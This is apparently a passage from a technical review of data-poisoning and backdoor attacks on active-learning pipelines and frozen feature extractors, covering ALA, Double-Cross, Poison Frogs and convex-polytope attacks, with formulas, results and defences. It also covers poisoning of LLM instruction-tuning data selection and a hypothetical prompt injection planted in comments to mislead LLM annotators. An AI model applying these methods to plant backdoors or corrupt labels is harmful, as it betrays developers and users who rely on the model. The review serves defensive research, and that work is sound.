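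For the CIFAR-10 tests, Zhi and colleagues built the pool from the 10,000 standard test images and corrupted each one until the model misclassified it. The learner requested labels for 10% of the pool in ten equal rounds, with stored labels in place of an annotator. The attack poisoned 50 images, or 0.5% of the pool. The trigger, called SIG, was a wave pattern of lighter and darker bands across the image. The table compares poison without any search to poison after 15 rounds of search.

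| Acquisition function | Selection rate, no search | Selection rate, with search | Attack success, no search | Attack success, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |

Random selection picked close to 10% of the poisoned images, as expected when the learner labels 10% of the pool. Under entropy selection, choosing hard images alone roughly tripled that rate, and the search tripled it again. The first five rounds of the search produced most of the gain, raising the rate to 75.9%.

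Margin sampling resisted the attack much better, probably because the attacker's search maximised entropy. Suppose the model gives one class a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08. Entropy and least confidence both rank this image highly, because its entropy is about 2.18, close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30, and its top probability is low. But its margin is 0.20, so margin sampling would rank it below an image split evenly between two classes, which has a margin of zero and an entropy of only 0.69. An attacker who knew that the victim used margin sampling could search for small margins instead. Zhi and colleagues say that ALA can use any uncertainty measure, but they report only the search for entropy, so it would be unwise to treat margin sampling as a defence.

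### How selection concentrates the poison

Half a percent sounds like very little poison, but the labelled data contained much more. The poison's share of the new labels is $rP/B$, as before, where $r$ is the poison selection rate, $P$ the number of poisoned images and $B$ the number of labels. Dividing top and bottom by the pool size $N$ expresses it through the poisoned fraction of the pool, $q$, and the fraction that the learner labels, $b$:

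$$\frac{rP}{B} = \frac{r\,(P/N)}{B/N} = \frac{qr}{b}$$

For ALA under entropy this gives

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.894}{0.10} \approx 0.045$$

So poison made up about 4.5% of the new labels, compared with 1.5% without the search and 0.4% under random selection. Selection concentrates the poison by a factor of $r/b$, here 8.9. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, this factor can't exceed $1/b$. That limit is 10 when the user labels a tenth of the pool and 100 when the user labels a hundredth.

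The concentration of poisoned images was far higher in the first round, when the learner labelled only 1% of the pool. Under entropy sampling, it picked all of that 89.4% in this round. By the same formula, about 45 of its first 100 labels went to poisoned images, rising to 73 when 1% of the pool was poisoned. Later rounds added almost nothing. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to the model's boundaries moving after the first retraining, since the search had tuned the images to the original model.

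### Selected, but not always effective

To measure how much selection limited the attack, Zhi and colleagues forced every poisoned image into the first round. Attack success was then 46.0%, only slightly above the 43.7% that ALA reached under entropy. They call 46.0% an estimated upper bound, though the result under least confidence was slightly higher. With SIG on CIFAR-10, then, the attack was limited mainly by how well the model could learn the trigger from 50 images, and very little by selection.

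The headline figure of up to 94% comes from a different dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 1% of the pool poisoned. Random selection reached 84.4% with the same poison, even though it picked only about 11% of the poisoned images, or roughly 30. The trigger was therefore very easy to learn on this data, and steering the selection added about ten points.

Even that ten-point gain is uncertain. With 0.5% of the SVHN pool poisoned, attack success under random selection ranged from 51% to 74% across four tests that differed only in how long the search had run, which does not affect random selection. Each result was an average of three repeats. The gains on CIFAR-10 are better evidence for ALA because they are larger relative to the random baseline, which stayed between 14.6% and 17.7% on that dataset.

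The other trigger, CL, adds a small patch and slightly distorts the rest of the image so that the network has to rely on the patch. On SVHN with 1% poison, the learner selected 67% of the CL images under entropy, so they met the first condition. They failed the second, because attack success was 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, and forcing all the poison into the training set made no difference.

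On CIFAR-10, the learner selected 81% of the CL images, but attack success reached only 25.0%. Zhi and colleagues think SIG did better because it is easier to learn. That doesn't fit their control test, where 50 forced CL images gave 55.1%, more than SIG's 46.0%. The 19% of images that the learner didn't select can't explain the gap either. When they doubled the poison to 100 images, the learner selected 74 of them, but attack success was still only 33.8%, well below the result for 50 forced images.

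They report one forced result for all search lengths, so the forced images had presumably not gone through the search. If so, the changes that got the CL images selected also made them worse at teaching the trigger, which would be an example of the conflict between the two conditions in a clean-label attack. Forcing in the searched images would settle this, but they don't report that test.

With either trigger, accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 data was about 55% to 58%, compared with 55% without poison, so an owner who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

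### Poisoning before and after selection

ALA's attacker poisons data before selection, while the attacker in most of the Delft experiments does so after it. Mendez compared the two approaches on the small network, using two subtle triggers, two poison rates and all three datasets. The attacker picked images at random and made no attempt to get them selected. Poisoning after selection had the higher attack success rate in all twelve comparisons. With the warping trigger on CIFAR-10 and a 1% poison rate, the success rate was 89%, against 51% for poisoning before selection. With the same trigger on MNIST and a 5% poison rate, both approaches exceeded 99%.

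A 1% poisoning rate before selection means 1% of the whole pool, or 474 of 47,400 images on CIFAR-10. After selection, it means 15 images in each batch of 1,500, or 225 over 15 rounds. The learner labelled 47% of the pool, so if it had picked poisoned images as often as clean ones, about 225 of the 474 would have been selected. The comparison is therefore fairer than it first appears, but Mendez doesn't report how many were actually selected, so it's unclear whether the poison was picked less often or had less effect once selected.

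A learner that labels half its pool (nearly three quarters for GTSRB) is also hardly selective. With a budget of 500 labels, about five of those 474 images would be labelled if images were chosen at random. When the labelling budget is small, an attacker who acts before selection needs something like ALA's search.

Poisoning before selection also reduced clean accuracy more in all twelve comparisons. In the worst case, on GTSRB, accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with 14 points for poisoning after selection with the same trigger and rate. Poisoning after selection is more effective and harder to notice, and it doesn't require fooling the acquisition function, but the attacker needs access to the images that the learner has already chosen, for example at a firm that labels them.

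### What the attacker has to know, and what an annotator would see

ALA depends on having the victim's weights. When Zhi and colleagues made the poison on a model with a different design, or even just a different random starting point, both the selection rate and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. Two models can be equally accurate and still be unsure about different images. Common methods for making attacks transfer between models, such as searching on several models at once, didn't help. This failure to transfer is the most reassuring result in the study, though the paper gives no figures for it.

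Few outsiders could get a private model's weights just before it selects a batch. The attack would be easier if the victim used a frozen public feature extractor, because the attacker's model and the victim's would then differ only in the head and might well give uncertain predictions on the same images. Zhi and colleagues trained whole networks and didn't test frozen extractors, which people with a few hundred labels usually use.

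They also describe the poison as undetectable to human annotators, but they report no test with people and used stored labels in place of annotators. There are reasons to doubt the claim. The SIG pattern lightens and darkens the picture in six waves, by up to 50 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about a fifth of the full range. An annotator labelling the first batch of 100 would also see the same kind of object with the same bands across it in about 45 of the images.

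However, every picture in that pool was already noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted, and an annotator paid to name the object may not question the stripes. Only a test with people can settle this, and the only existing one used an earlier attack, Double-Cross.

### Other selectors and other annotators

There still seems to be no published attack that exploits diversity-based acquisition functions. Zhi and colleagues suspected that these functions were also vulnerable, perhaps through distances between features, but left this for later work. The closest studies from 2026 address different problems. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tested several selection methods on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, but aimed to pick a subset with almost no poison in it. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker uses diversity to choose which images to give a trigger and a false label.

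Selection attacks have spread to text, in a somewhat different setting. Developers who fine-tune language models often collect far more instructions and answers than they need, score them automatically and keep only the best. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied a supplier who plants harmful records in that data. They identified the same two conditions and the same conflict, since rewriting a record to score higher tends to make it less harmful. Their attacker writes several versions of each record that all keep the harmful content, then submits the one that scores best.

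They also derive the concentration factor $r/b$, in slightly different notation. For records that teach a model to refuse harmless requests, choosing the best-scoring version raised the factor from 1.21 to 6.07 with one selector, and the trained model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 94%. A different selector slightly diluted the same kind of poison, with a factor of 0.93. The first selector rejected every record containing insecure code, so a selector can resist one kind of poison and still be vulnerable to another.

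Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, report that over 90% of their optimised poison survived a filter that discarded 90% of the data, and that its effect carried over to other models. The contrast with ALA may arise because a quality filter usually scores data with a fixed model that an attacker can copy or approximate, whereas uncertainty sampling uses the victim's own weights, which change every round. In both text studies the attacker also supplies the answers, so no annotator labels the poison before the model trains on it.

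In active learning, the annotator may soon be a language model too. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used a collection of 278,000 German TikTok comments to train hate speech classifiers. Classifiers trained on many labels from language models did better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the human annotator with the combined answers of several language models and tries to detect unreliable labels. Both papers treat wrong labels as accidental rather than planted by an attacker.

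That could be a risky assumption for text pools. *PromptLocate* (2025) explains that text from an untrusted source can contain instructions that a language model follows instead of doing its task. An attacker might therefore plant a comment containing an instruction to the annotator to give it a particular label. If that worked, an outsider could get false labels into the training set without access to the labelling process, and would no longer be limited to clean-label attacks. None of these studies tested this attack.

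## A test with human annotators on a commercial labelling service

Four years before ALA, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, paid workers on an Amazon labelling service to label poisoned images. Their attack, Double-Cross, has to get past both the acquisition function and the annotator, and stored labels can't show whether an annotator would hesitate over a poisoned image.

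Their example is a filter that blocks racist advertisements. The attacker submits harmless advertisements with a faint pattern, and annotators correctly mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the filter treats the pattern as a sign of an acceptable advertisement, so the attacker can put it on racist ones.

This attacker is an outsider who doesn't know the model's weights or design, whereas ALA's attacker needs the weights. The outsider can send inputs to the model, see its outputs and submit images to the stream it learns from. The simulations sent every image with a margin below 0.3 for labelling, with no limit on the number.

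### Training a trigger to be faint and likely to be selected

Most backdoor triggers do nothing to get an image selected. A cat with a small square in the corner of the picture probably still looks like a cat to the model, so the model stays confident and doesn't request a label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce a pattern of noise that makes the model less sure. The attacker adds the noise to pictures of the target class, sends them to the model and adjusts the generator according to the answers. In simplified form, the generator learns to minimise

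$$M(\lVert t \rVert) + S(x + t)$$

where $t$ is the trigger and $x$ is a picture. The first term, $M$, penalises a trigger that is too strong, because an annotator might notice it. It also penalises one that is too weak, which stops the generator from shrinking the pattern to nothing. The second term, $S$, penalises triggered pictures that the model would be unlikely to select.

In the grey-box version, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores and knows that the acquisition function uses margins, so $S$ can be proportional to the margin.

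The black-box attacker sees only the predicted label and doesn't know the acquisition function. Here $S$ penalises pictures that the model still classifies correctly, on the theory that a model's confidence is often low when its prediction is wrong. Misclassification is a rough substitute for uncertainty, because a model that labels a rottweiler as a bear with 90% confidence is wrong but wouldn't select the picture for labelling. It would select a picture that it correctly labels "rottweiler" by 0.40 to 0.35, although $S$ counts that picture as a failure.

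If the model doesn't select some of the attacker's pictures, the attacker can make up for it by submitting more. But a single odd-looking picture could alert an annotator, so the training penalises unusually strong triggers more heavily than pictures that the model fails to select.

The attacker plants the backdoor by putting the same trigger on every picture, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The noise may also help, because a model learns more from correctly labelled pictures that it classifies with low confidence.

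Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker can use a stronger trigger, because no annotator has to label the images that contain it. In some tests the trigger was four times as strong as during training. Strengthening it raised the success rate but also makes it easier to see, which could matter if people review the model's decisions.

### Results in simulation

The main simulations attacked a ResNet-50 model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. After retraining, the model assigned over 90% of images containing the trigger to the class the attacker chose, and it was as accurate as before on clean images.

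That percentage understates the size of the attack. In one test with the class "Rottweiler", the model trained on 778 triggered images, all in that class. They made up about 0.06% of the total, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,280 photographs on average, so there were roughly three triggered rottweilers for every five clean ones. With a limit of 256 triggered images the attack worked less well, but repeating it with another 256 in a second round gave a higher success rate than 512 in one round.

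The attack was less effective on small images. Over all ten classes, the black-box version averaged 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers on which ALA reached 94%. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found it harder to create suitable noise for small images. They also tuned the trigger's strength on only one CIFAR-10 class, cats, so an attacker who tuned it for each class might do better.

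These averages came after 50 rounds of retraining, with new triggered images in every round. On CIFAR-10, an average of 28 triggered images got through per round, equal to 0.6% of the 5,000 images in the target class. Over the whole attack, that adds up to about 1,400 images. A company that retrains its model once a week would need almost a year to complete 50 rounds.

The attacker also had to query the victim model up to about 520,000 times to train one generator on ImageNet. At one query per second, that would take six days, and a service that limits or monitors queries might well detect the attack. Stopping early still produced a trigger that the model could learn, but it was usually more visible. Some generators produced faint triggers with few queries, depending on their random starting point.

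All of these victims had large labelled datasets. A project with 500 labels could not include 778 poisoned images, and the simulations don't show whether a few dozen could plant a faint trigger in a model trained on so little data.

### Paid workers on SageMaker

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set up their own ResNet-50 on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building machine-learning models. SageMaker's labelling service could send images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Because the model was their own, the test harmed no customers, and their university's ethics board approved it. They kept the service's default setting, which sent any image with a margin below 0.5 to a human for labelling.

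All the triggered images passed selection. This was almost inevitable, because they came from the earlier simulations, which used the same kind of model and a stricter threshold of 0.3. The result shows that the default setting offered no extra protection, but it adds little evidence that an outsider could get images past somebody else's model.

The labelling test was more informative. It used 1,000 images in two sets of 500, one for each version of the attack. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes. In three classes, recreational vehicle (RV), rottweiler and crayfish, 35 of the 100 images carried the trigger. The other two classes, hummingbird and great grey owl, had only clean images. Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five classes or "unsure". Three workers labelled each image, and all 3,000 labels came back in less than an hour.

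The annotators gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted and 99.1% of the clean images the correct label. The table gives the share of correct labels in the three target classes.

| Class | Clean, grey-box set | Triggered, grey-box | Clean, black-box set | Triggered, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Rottweiler | 98.5% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
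| Crayfish | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 91.4% |

Each set had 35 triggered images per class, so these percentages mean that only four of the 210 triggered images failed to get the desired label. All four were crayfish that the workers marked "unsure". They marked no clean crayfish "unsure", so the noise may have made some crayfish harder to recognise. Four images are too few to be confident, especially as both sets used the same 500 photographs.

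Double-Cross is a clean-label attack, so workers gave the attacker's label by answering correctly, though Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this step as misleading the annotators. The 98.1% therefore measures whether people could still recognise the object under the noise. A worker who noticed a strange pattern on a rottweiler would still have chosen "Rottweiler", and the form had no option for reporting the pattern.

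The task was also easy, since an RV looks nothing like an owl and only a very strong trigger would make anyone confuse them. If the choices had included other breeds of dog, the noise might have caused more mistakes.

Nobody warned the workers about manipulated images. This was realistic, since Amazon's guidelines for setting up such tasks didn't mention them, but the test therefore can't show what a warned annotator would notice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also did not report retraining the model on the workers' labels, and relied on the simulations for the claim that a backdoor would result.

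### How the service selects examples today

Amazon's labelling service, Ground Truth, still works in a broadly similar way. According to Amazon's guide *Automate data labeling*, the service first sends people a random sample to label. It trains a model on part of that sample and uses the rest to find a confidence threshold above which the model's labels should be at least 95% accurate for images and text. The model then labels everything above the threshold, people label some of the low-confidence examples, and the cycle repeats.

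For these built-in tasks, the service adjusts the threshold to the data and uses confidence scores instead of a fixed margin of 0.5. This probably wouldn't stop Double-Cross. The top two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so if the margin is below 0.3, the top one is below 0.65. Such images would usually get low confidence scores too, although some might not be sent to annotators because the number of human labels is limited. AWS also still describes a workflow for customers who bring their own model, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did.

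An attacker could also exploit the automatic labels, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention but did not test. The attacker would design a trigger that makes the model confidently assign an image to the target class. The image would then enter the training data with that label, even if it were false, without anyone looking at it. The 95% target offers little protection because it describes average accuracy on ordinary images, and an attacker can design images that the model mislabels.

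Nobody can now repeat the 2020 test with the same kind of workers. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, which also removed its workers from Ground Truth, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers can still use their own staff or a specialist labelling company. Those annotators may know the project better and notice more, but we can't tell from the 2020 results.

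Crowd workers' methods had also changed since 2020. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete their tasks. If annotators pass images to a model, people may never see the trigger.

### Whether people notice poison when they look for it

Other researchers have warned people about poisoned data and asked them to find it. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people learned how the attack worked, then judged whether photographs of traffic signs were genuine. They saw 25 clean photographs and 25 poisoned ones for each type of trigger. With older triggers, at most 7.7% of their answers were wrong. WaNet's own trigger, which slightly warps the image, was much harder to find. People mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

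A more recent test, in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), found no sign that people could see the trigger. The paper studies poisoning attacks on projects that add computer-generated images to their training data. Twenty people tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They had learned what triggers typically look like and knew that every group contained a poisoned image, but they did no better than guessing. Ordinary annotators have neither advantage, so this is stronger evidence of an invisible trigger than the SageMaker test. However, these triggers did not also have to make a model uncertain, a requirement that might make triggers easier to see.

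The visibility of poisoned text also depends on the trigger. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* argues that annotators can easily spot and remove the ungrammatical or odd phrases used in many earlier attacks, and that researchers had rarely tested properly whether people notice such attacks. For computer code, *SABER* (2024) reports that participants found fewer examples of its poison than of two older kinds, and took longer to find them. But the study had only three participants, all graduate students who knew about poisoning, so the result is weak evidence about professional programmers.

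Warning annotators therefore seems worthwhile against crude triggers but of little use against the faintest ones. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that their noise becomes visible when an annotator zooms in, but an attacker can change the pattern, which makes it hard to tell annotators what to look for. Inspecting every image closely also slows labelling.

However, an attacker usually needs dozens or hundreds of poisoned images to pass, while a defender may need to catch only a few to start an investigation. If annotators had a button for reporting strange images, they might expose an attack like WaNet even if they noticed only a modest share of the poisoned images. They would also report some clean images, so somebody would have to check the reports. None of these studies tested such a system during ordinary labelling.

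### Robust training and the problem with filtering

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried adversarially robust training, a defence that doesn't depend on annotators. It trains a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, which should make the model ignore faint noise. They used it in every round of retraining a CIFAR-10 model, then looked for settings of their attack that would still work.

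The success rate fell from over 60% to 15.5% with one trigger strength, and to 23.2% with a stronger trigger at test time. They ran the second test for only 20 rounds, compared with 50 for the first, and thought more computing time might raise its success rate by up to ten percentage points. They concluded that robust training makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. That seems fair, because a model with 90% accuracy on ten classes would misclassify only about 1% of other classes' images as the target class if its errors were spread evenly. The triggers were somewhat visible in these tests, so the defence may make an attacker's images easier for an annotator to notice.

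Robust training reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. At the strength they used, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 95% to 90%, doubling the number of errors. A stronger version reduced it to 81%. They didn't test the defence on ImageNet because the available robust ImageNet models lost at least 20% in accuracy.

Another defence would be to filter out unusual images before training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the purpose of active learning, which is to find examples the model can't yet classify reliably. In malware detection, for example, an anomaly detector may rate a new kind of malware as just as unusual as a poisoned file. A filter strict enough to remove both would protect the model from the attack but also prevent it from learning about the new malware.

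They leave it to later work to find a filter that removes triggered images and keeps useful ones. Every image in their attack carries the same noise, whereas photographs of a genuinely new object usually differ in background, lighting and angle. A filter could therefore reject images that share a pattern with many other selected images, and accept those that are only unusual. An attacker might respond by varying the trigger, but that would probably make the trigger harder for the model to learn.

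## Experiments with feature collisions on a known pre-trained model

The attacker in Double-Cross needed up to 520,000 queries to learn what makes a victim's model uncertain, and the attacker in ALA needed the victim's current weights. If the victim uses a frozen public extractor, an attacker can do a lot of damage without either. The attacker downloads the same extractor, runs an image through it and gets exactly the features that the victim's head will receive. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the extractor, as some other attacks do.

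The head $g$ stays private, but it sees an image only through its features $f(x)$. If two images have the same features, every possible head gives them the same prediction, whatever labels it learned from:

$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$$

The attacker can therefore work on $f$ alone. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph contains 150,528 colour values, and ResNet-50 reduces them to 2,048 features, so many different images have nearly the same features. The attacker has to find an image that still looks like a dog to the annotator but whose features match those of one particular fish photograph.

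### Making one image collide with another

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target image $t$, such as a photograph of a fish that the finished model should call a dog. The attacker never alters this image, and only needs to know it in advance. The attacker also picks a base image $b$, an ordinary picture of a dog, and looks for the poisoned image $p$:

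$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate image's features and the fish's. The second is the squared difference between the candidate's pixels and the dog's, weighted by $\beta$. If $\beta$ were zero, the search could return the fish itself, which an annotator would label "fish". If $\beta$ were huge, it would return the dog with its pixels and features unchanged. For values in between, the search alternates between a step that moves the features towards the fish's and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the dog's.

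The annotator truthfully labels the result "dog". To see why this changes the prediction for the fish, take a linear head that computes $w \cdot z + c$ for features $z$ and predicts "dog" if the result is positive. After training, suppose $p$ lies a distance $m$ inside the dog side of the boundary, so that $w \cdot f(p) + c = m \lVert w \rVert$. The fish's score is then

$$w \cdot f(t) + c \;=\; m\lVert w \rVert + w \cdot \big(f(t) - f(p)\big) \;\ge\; \lVert w \rVert \big(m - \lVert f(t) - f(p) \rVert\big)$$

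If the two images' features are closer together than $m$, this is positive and the head must call the fish a dog.

So the attack also depends on the head fitting the poison's label with some margin. At first the head classifies $p$ as a fish, because it has a fish's features, and training has to move the boundary to correct this one example. This is easy with a small dataset, because a linear head with more weights than training examples can usually fit any set of labels. Shafahi and colleagues' head had 2,048 weights and 1,801 examples (900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image). A user with 500 labels and the same extractor would have about four times as many weights as examples.

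Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times on a frozen InceptionV3 network, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image. It succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. An earlier method succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack. The attack still worked every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. It also worked on all 100 targets in a test with cats as a third class.

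Fine-tuning made the attack much harder. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network, one poisoned image was not enough. Retraining adjusted the early layers, which can't happen with a frozen feature extractor, and this moved the poison's features back among those of its own class while the target's stayed where they were. The attack needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity. With these, the network classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

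These experiments add the poison directly to the training set. In active learning, it would have to be selected from the pool, and a collision could easily fail at that step. Until the head is trained on the poisoned dog, it classifies the dog just as it does the target fish. If it classifies both with high confidence, uncertainty sampling selects neither. An attacker would do better to choose a target that the head classifies with low confidence. Such targets are also easier to attack. When all layers were trained, attacks succeeded on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified least confidently, 17 percentage points more than on random ones.

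### Surrounding the target

A collision computed on one feature extractor may not occur on another. Goldblum and colleagues describe how an attacker who isn't sure which public model the victim uses can collect many of them and search for poison that collides on all of them. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found two problems with this approach. First, each extra model adds hundreds or thousands of features to match, so the search often produces poison in which the target is visible. One of their poisoned pictures of a hook contained almost a whole fish. Second, poison that collides on every model the attacker has probably won't collide on one the attacker hasn't seen.

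Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several poisoned images and doesn't require any of them to match the target. Their features only have to surround the target's. In mathematical terms, the target's features must be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

If a linear head puts every poisoned image on the dog side, then

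$$w \cdot f(t) + c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \big(w \cdot f(p_j) + c\big) > 0$$

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. For example, if two poisons have features $(0, 10)$ and $(0, -10)$ and the target is at $(0, 0)$, then the target is 10 units from each of them. But any straight line with both poisons on one side has the target on that side too. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse. If the target lies outside the region that the poisons span, some linear head will get every poison's label right and still reject the target.

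In practice, the attacker minimises the remaining gap over $m$ substitute extractors $f_1, \dots, f_m$, with a limit on how far any pixel can change:

$$\min \;\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_j c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j) \big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t) \rVert^2}$$

Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one extractor from dominating. The weights $c_j^{(i)}$ can differ between extractors, so the target can be in a different part of the surrounded region for each one. The attacker also switches off random parts of the substitutes during the search, which simulates having many more of them.

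Zhu and colleagues had the victim train a head on 500 CIFAR-10 images, about the size of a small labelling project. Five of the images were poisoned ships, intended to make the victim classify one particular frog image as a ship. They repeated the attack for 50 frog images, using 18 substitute networks with six architectures, and the victims included two architectures not among those six. Plain feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any victim, while the convex polytope attack succeeded close to or more than half the time on most. The convex polytope attack still transferred to unseen architectures when the substitutes and the victim had been trained on entirely separate images.

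However, all those images came from CIFAR-10, and every trial used the same two classes. Zhu and colleagues also chose training settings that made the victim model overfit, since the guarantee holds only if the head predicts every poison's label correctly.

The objective reaches its minimum as soon as the target touches the edge of the surrounded region, so a slightly different extractor may put the target back outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tries to fix this weakness by pushing the target towards the centre, and reports success rates about 50% higher on some victims.

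### The same attacks under common conditions

The early papers tested their attacks on different networks, with different limits on how much an image could change, and often on only one pair of classes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) rebuilt the original experiments with randomly chosen images and 100 trials each, then changed one condition at a time. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland is an author of this paper and both earlier ones, so the team was not hostile to this research.

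| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Ordinary preparation of the training images | 42% | 37% |
| No pixel changes by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pre-trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network has a different design | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

The second row adds random crops and flips during pre-training, which most practitioners already use, and standardises pixel values. Also switching to a more common optimiser for pre-training left feature collision at 51% but lowered the convex polytope attack to 12% or 19% (the paper gives both figures). The last row matters for physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to fail to detect a particular car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take.

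The feature collision column started from the harder 2018 experiment, which used 50 poisoned images and retrained every layer, so it doesn't contradict the perfect score on dogs and fish. The limit on pixel changes hurt the attack so badly because the original version had no fixed limit, and some of its poisons were visibly damaged. One cat had become unrecognisable, so an honest annotator might not have labelled it "cat".

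Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a common benchmark that is closer to how people with few labels work. They pre-train the extractor on CIFAR-100, freeze it, and train the head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class. The attacker can alter 25 images, by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel.

| Attack | Victim uses the attacker's extractor | Victim uses a different extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
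| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |

On TinyImageNet, a dataset with larger pictures and more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial with the same extractor and in 10.5% of trials with a different one. Knowing the extractor matters far more than the choice of attack. The two polytope attacks mostly failed to transfer to other models with 25 poisoned images prepared on a single network, although transfer was supposed to be their main advantage.

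An attacker with more images and more substitutes could do much better. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the same extractor. Against different extractors it succeeded only 17% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the attacker prepared the poison on several networks at once. That supports Goldblum and colleagues' warning about collecting many public models, but 250 images is as many as a whole class contains. For each of the ten class names, Schwarzschild and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 Google image results came from the same website. The biggest source supplied between 5 and 14. An attacker who controls one popular site might get a tenth of a class, but hardly all of it.

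The size of the dataset also mattered, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. With five poisoned images among 500, feature collision succeeded about 2% of the time and the convex polytope attack 19%. This seems to conflict with the result that a single poisoned dog image among 1,801 images never failed. The head in the benchmark still had more weights than examples, so it could have fitted the odd labels, and image size is a more likely explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values to adjust, while a full-sized photograph has a hundred thousand or more, and Shafahi and colleagues found that larger base images needed fewer steps. The TinyImageNet results fit this explanation for two of the three attacks, though that test also allowed ten times as many poisoned images. If image size is the reason, tests on CIFAR-10 may understate the danger to projects that use ordinary photographs.

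Attack success rates also differ widely between targets, which averages don't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the same benchmark but sorted targets by how confidently clean models recognised them on average, across the whole of training and 100 random starts. Clean models classified all the targets correctly by the end of training.

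| Attack | Targets recognised most steadily | Targets recognised least steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the targets that are hardest to attack, and that defenders should give extra protection to the easiest. Whether the hardest or easiest targets matter more depends on whether the attacker can choose among them. An attacker who wants one specific photograph misclassified can't switch to an easier one, but an attacker who wants any of a thousand malicious files to get through can pick the easiest.

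### Collisions that an active learner keeps choosing

Müller and Böttinger instead used collisions to use up the labelling budget and ruin the model's accuracy, with no particular target. Their attacker can add altered images to the pool but can't influence the labels. The attacker knows which public extractor the victim uses, but not the head or the acquisition function.

The attacker takes images from every class and alters each of them so that its features land on the same point $\mu$. For each image $x_i$, the change $\delta_i$ is

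$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \lVert f(x_i + \delta) - \mu \rVert + \beta\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

This formula is nearly the same as the one in *Poison Frogs*, but with a fixed point in place of the target's features. The second term again keeps the change to each image small, so horses and ships are still recognisable, but the head receives the same input for both.

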